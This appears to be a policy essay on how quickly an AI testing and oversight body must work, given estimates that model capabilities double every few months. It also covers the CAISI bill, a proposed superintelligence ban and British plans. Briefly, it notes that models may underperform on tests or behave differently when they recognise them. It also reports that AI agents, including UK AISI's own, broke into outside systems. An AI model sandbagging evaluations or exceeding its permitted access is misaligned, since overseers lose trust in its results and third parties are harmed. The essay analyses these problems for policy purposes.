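The same protections can also keep an agency going when it deserves to lose support. In 1980, after a jump in oil prices, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal and shale. Congress gave it billions of dollars in advance so that it would not have to ask every year. Its goal was to bring production to 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Oil prices then fell, several of its leaders resigned amid questions about their conduct, and it supported only a handful of projects. Congress did not abolish it until the end of 1985.

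A much smaller body, the government's board of tea experts, lasted far longer. From 1897 it tasted imported tea and set quality standards, although food inspectors could have checked tea as they checked other imports. President Nixon tried to abolish the board in 1970, but the tea trade liked it, the law required it, and its cost of a few hundred thousand dollars a year was too small for most members of Congress to bother with. Congress repealed the law in 1996.

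## What an AI oversight body would need to keep pace

An AI oversight body has to work quickly, and how quickly depends on how fast AI models improve. The American government's tea tasters, whom a law kept at work for almost a century, did not face this pressure.

### How fast AI models improve

METR, the nonprofit that now has evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March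 2025.

METR earlier estimated that AI time horizons were doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post also predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

UK AISI measures models' hacking ability separately. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend. An earlier open letter from ministers to British businesses, which Quinn reported, gave a doubling time of four months.

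Other skills have grown at similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months for science questions, mathematics contests and software.

### Turning a delay into growth

If capabilities double at a steady rate, the growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(delay / doubling time)

ARIA took 23 months to go from announcement to legal existence. Suppose a government announced an AI testing body today and took as long to establish it. If the best time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 84-fold before the body legally existed, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work.

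The table repeats the calculation for delays at other agencies, using METR's rate and then the five-month rate for hacking.

| Delay | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's findings on Mythos Preview | 6 days | 0.05 | 1.04 times | 1.03 times |
| Average US federal hire | 101 days | 0.9 | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Average DIU prototype agreement | 172 days | 1.6 | 3 times | 2.2 times |
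| ARIA's founding | 23 months | 6.4 | 84 times | 24 times |
| CISA's reporting rule, up to White House review | 54.6 months | 15.2 | About 37,000 times | About 1,900 times |

The last row suggests that officials who need four and a half years to write a rule should not base it on what today's models can do. The row is not a forecast, since few trends last for 15 doublings.

At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold during the 359 days ARIA's bill spent in Parliament and eightfold during the 335 days of preparation that followed, or roughly 80-fold in all. If ministers had finished recruiting by the time the bill passed, the growth would have been only about tenfold. Running two long steps at the same time therefore limits this growth far more than shortening either by a few weeks.

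These figures apply to an agency founded now. ARIA waited during 2021 and 2022, when the older seven-month doubling time was a better guide. At that rate, growth over the wait would have been about tenfold.

A delay in founding the body also happens only once, while a slow test cycle affects every model. An evaluator that needed six months for each test would always be reporting on models with about a third of the time horizon of the newest ones.

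### What the calculation leaves out

A model's danger does not rise in proportion to its time horizon. A model that can do a week's work on accounting software may threaten nobody. METR (2026) cautions that the measure reflects how long tasks take humans, not how long a model can work independently. The measure alone cannot show that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share the graph as a sign of this.

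The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a small change in the doubling time matters over a long delay. During ARIA's 23 months, time horizons would grow 54-fold if they doubled every four months, compared with 84-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months.

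Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The sharpest criticism comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's graph with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR figures by converting another index, but a gap that large suggests the formula overstates how quickly AI changes ordinary work.

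Epoch AI, a research group, also found that several measures of capability had been improving faster since 2024. It warned that tasks whose results are hard to check may not have improved as quickly. But hacking, one of the most dangerous skills, is among the easiest to train because a computer can automatically check whether an attack succeeded.

The pace of AI development could also increase. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded from METR's November study of Anthropic that AI would automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He thought it only somewhat more likely than before that this automation would set off ever-faster progress, since a shortage of computing power could still hold progress back.

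A late start would do much more harm at an AI testing body than it did at ARIA, where it postponed some research. A testing body that opened 23 months late would miss several generations of models, and if one of them were open-weight, its developer could not recall it after a later warning.

### Founding, hiring and money

Starting a testing body by order, as Britain did with UK AISI, avoids most of the founding delay, but ministers need a reason to follow it with a statute. A founding order could expire after two years, so that they would have to introduce a bill or close the body. A useful agency could then close because Parliament had no time for the bill, so it would be safer to allow one extension by a vote.

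The body should also have its hiring approvals before it opens. A class approval like UK AISI's could be ready by then if the recruitment regulator helped plan the body.

Fixed terms are reasonable for this work because, at the rate METR reports, models' time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years, and some skills will become outdated. But if a whole team leaves at once, its experience with earlier models goes with it. Staggering the terms would avoid this.

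Funding should cover several years and rise with the cost of testing. UK AISI's token limit had already cut short some of Mythos Preview's simulated attacks. Longer tasks probably need more computing power, so an evaluator with a flat budget may have to run fewer or shorter tests each year, and short tests can make a model look safer than it is. An annual budget also leaves little room to respond when a new model costs more to test than expected. A commitment of three or four years seems about right, because a longer one could keep the body funded after it is needed. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation got billions in advance and survived after its purpose had largely gone.

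### Powers that grow with the models

A legislature cannot pass a law for each generation of models, but it can grant an oversight body powers in advance, as Congress did for the TSA, and specify the conditions that trigger them.

For AI, the trigger could be a test result. A law might require a developer to meet a set standard for protecting a model and limiting who can use it once the model can break into a realistic company network without help. The testing body would report the result, and the duty would begin as soon as the regulator confirmed it. The AI Act mostly relies on the computing power used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance but which is a crude guide to what a model can do.

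Triggers of this kind have problems too. A developer would have a reason to make its model do badly on the test, and a model may recognize the test and behave differently. Tests also stop being useful, as UK AISI's two simulated networks did within months. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. If time horizons grow tenfold in a year, a threshold set at the level of today's best model will be a tenth of the best model's time horizon a year later, and many smaller developers will have passed it. If the threshold marks a real danger, the regulator should cover those developers and needs the staff to do it. Raising the threshold just to keep the workload steady would defeat its purpose.

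A legal right of access would remove a delay the testing body cannot plan for. The formula gives growth of only about 11% over the 17 days UK AISI went without new American models, but the institute could not know when the interruption would end. The government of the country where a developer is based can enforce such a right most easily, so Britain has a stake in whether CAISI gets one.

The oversight body should have a right of access but no power to punish. That power belongs with a separate regulator, much as it does for Britain's air accident investigators. But the regulator may be slow to act on findings it did not produce, much as the CIA was slow to adopt products In-Q-Tel had found for it. The law could require the regulator to respond publicly to each serious finding within 30 days, although deadlines usually help only modestly.

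### Staff who use AI themselves

Most of these changes speed up an agency only once, but AI models keep improving, so an agency whose staff use them well may keep getting faster. UK AISI already uses one model to grade another's answers, and AI can also write test software or sort thousands of public comments.

AI is much less useful for the parts of evaluation that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People still have to decide what to test and what the results mean.

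This limits how much time AI can save. If AI made half the work on a rule ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the total time would fall by 45%. CISA's four and a half years would become two and a half, which is still more than eight doublings at METR's rate.

An agency that uses AI also has to buy it, usually from a company it oversees. The agency should probably use models from at least two developers, never let a model evaluate its own work, and have people check a sample of the results. It also needs to monitor its AI agents. After UK AISI's own agents attacked an outside software project in July, the institute began tightening their internet access and adding real-time monitoring, Narayan told Parliament.

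### The CAISI bill

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would put CAISI into law. The bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many critical technical experts CAISI could hire.

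The bill has almost no founding delay, because CAISI already exists and has tested models for two years. It would do less to keep CAISI fast over time. It authorizes $20 million, but Congress would still decide each year how much to provide. A flat sum for six years also makes little sense if testing gets more expensive, and Congress would have to pass another law to raise the hiring cap. A statute alone wouldn't bring back CAISI's public reports either, since the weapons-testing office had a statute and still lost its public reports. A duty to publish, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, would do more for CAISI than legal existence alone.

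The bill also has to pass before this Congress ends in early January, or its supporters must introduce it again. In September some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess scheduled to last about seven weeks until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about a third in seven weeks.

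Democrats will then control both houses. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Obernolte is also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a wider draft that would put CAISI into law, add rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws could lose the draft support from people who want stricter rules.

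### A Department of AI and a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a much stronger body in September. Their bill would create a cabinet-level agency and ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say advanced development would stop until the agency was "up and running" and had set rules.

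The pause would largely remove the harm from a delay in founding the agency, because American models would not advance while it hired its staff. The pause would also reverse the incentive in CISA's rule, because companies would lose money every month it lasted and want the agency to open quickly. But they would also press the agency to approve weak rules, or press Congress to end the pause early. If the agency took as long over its rules as CISA has, the pause would last more than four years.

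How quickly the agency worked over time would depend on the president. A cabinet secretary needs Senate confirmation, and CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025. A president who disliked the department could leave it without leaders, but the pause would then continue, so even the department's opponents would have a reason to fill the posts. Sanders and Casar do not explain in their summary who would decide that the agency was ready.

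The bill has little chance while Donald Trump is president, because he describes AI as a race that the United States must win. Even some people who worry about superintelligence have not endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

### British plans and existing regulators

Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit Britain will host in November 2027. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times longer by then. Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timetable could change dramatically. UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

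The quicker route in Britain is to add to a bill that ministers already have under way. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen security rules for services such as hospitals and power companies, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are considering how to cover serious AI incidents and near misses under the same system, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Adding to an existing bill avoids the wait for parliamentary time, which took up most of ARIA's year in Parliament. But so far the plan would not give UK AISI a statute or a right of access, so it would still need the support of prime ministers and companies to stay fast.

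British ministers have proposed leaving AI oversight to existing regulators, which would not require a new agency. These regulators also have courts, inspectors and budgets behind them, which gives them a good start toward acting quickly over the long term.

Yet a minister defending this approach in the Commons also pointed to the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which gave the government powers to regulate chatbots that existing rules did not cover, according to Westminster Brief. Closing that gap required a new law. This summer's incidents, in which AI agents got into outside computer systems, are another warning. Narayan told Parliament that the affected organizations had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards, although he also thought that established precautions by the agents' operators would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. Regulators would also compete for the same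 few AI specialists if each hired its own.

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported in September that the White House prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies can sign an accord quickly, but they can also quickly stop honoring it. Casar objected that no other industry sets its own tolerance for risk.

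### What speed can cost

Agencies spend much of their time hearing objections. An agency that acts in days makes decisions for people who had no chance to comment, and with AI the stakes may be very large. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes a description of frontier AI as "also a question of democratic power". Elected legislators should therefore choose the triggers and duties in advance, after public debate, and leave only their application to officials. They should also limit how often an agency can renew an emergency order. This approach preserves much of the speed, but it cannot fully replace consultation, because people cannot comment in advance on a danger nobody has foreseen.

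Quick findings are also more likely to be wrong. METR had unusually good access for its November study of Anthropic, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were certain how to combine it. A rushed evaluator might pick one interpretation and alarm hospitals and banks needlessly, or wrongly reassure them. It could publish a provisional result within days and a fuller one weeks later, but journalists and ministers may remember only the first.

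Independence from industry is probably the hardest of these to protect, because a testing body can work quickly largely because companies supply its recruits, the unreleased models and often the AI tools its staff use. A legal right of access and secure public funding would reduce that dependence. Public funding can also pay for longer waiting periods before staff join a company whose models they have tested, though stricter rules on this would put off some of the best candidates.

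### Slowing AI instead

The formula has two inputs, the delay and the doubling time, and an agency controls only the delay. Governments and companies could lengthen the doubling time. If it rose from 3.6 months to 7.2, growth during a 23-month delay would fall from 84-fold to about ninefold. No reform of hiring or purchasing could do as much, because a doubling time twice as long has the same effect as cutting every delay in half.

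Support for slowing AI development now goes beyond campaigners. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on governments to "pace the frontier", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The main objection is that a country that slows down alone may fall behind, and some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Slowing down would also delay useful things such as new medicines.

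Governments would also need a capable oversight body to enforce a slowdown. The body would have to check that companies are keeping to the limit, which requires access to their models and computing centers, and staff who understand what they find there. If a government agreed to a slowdown before it had such a body, it would still be setting one up when other countries most wanted proof that its companies were complying.
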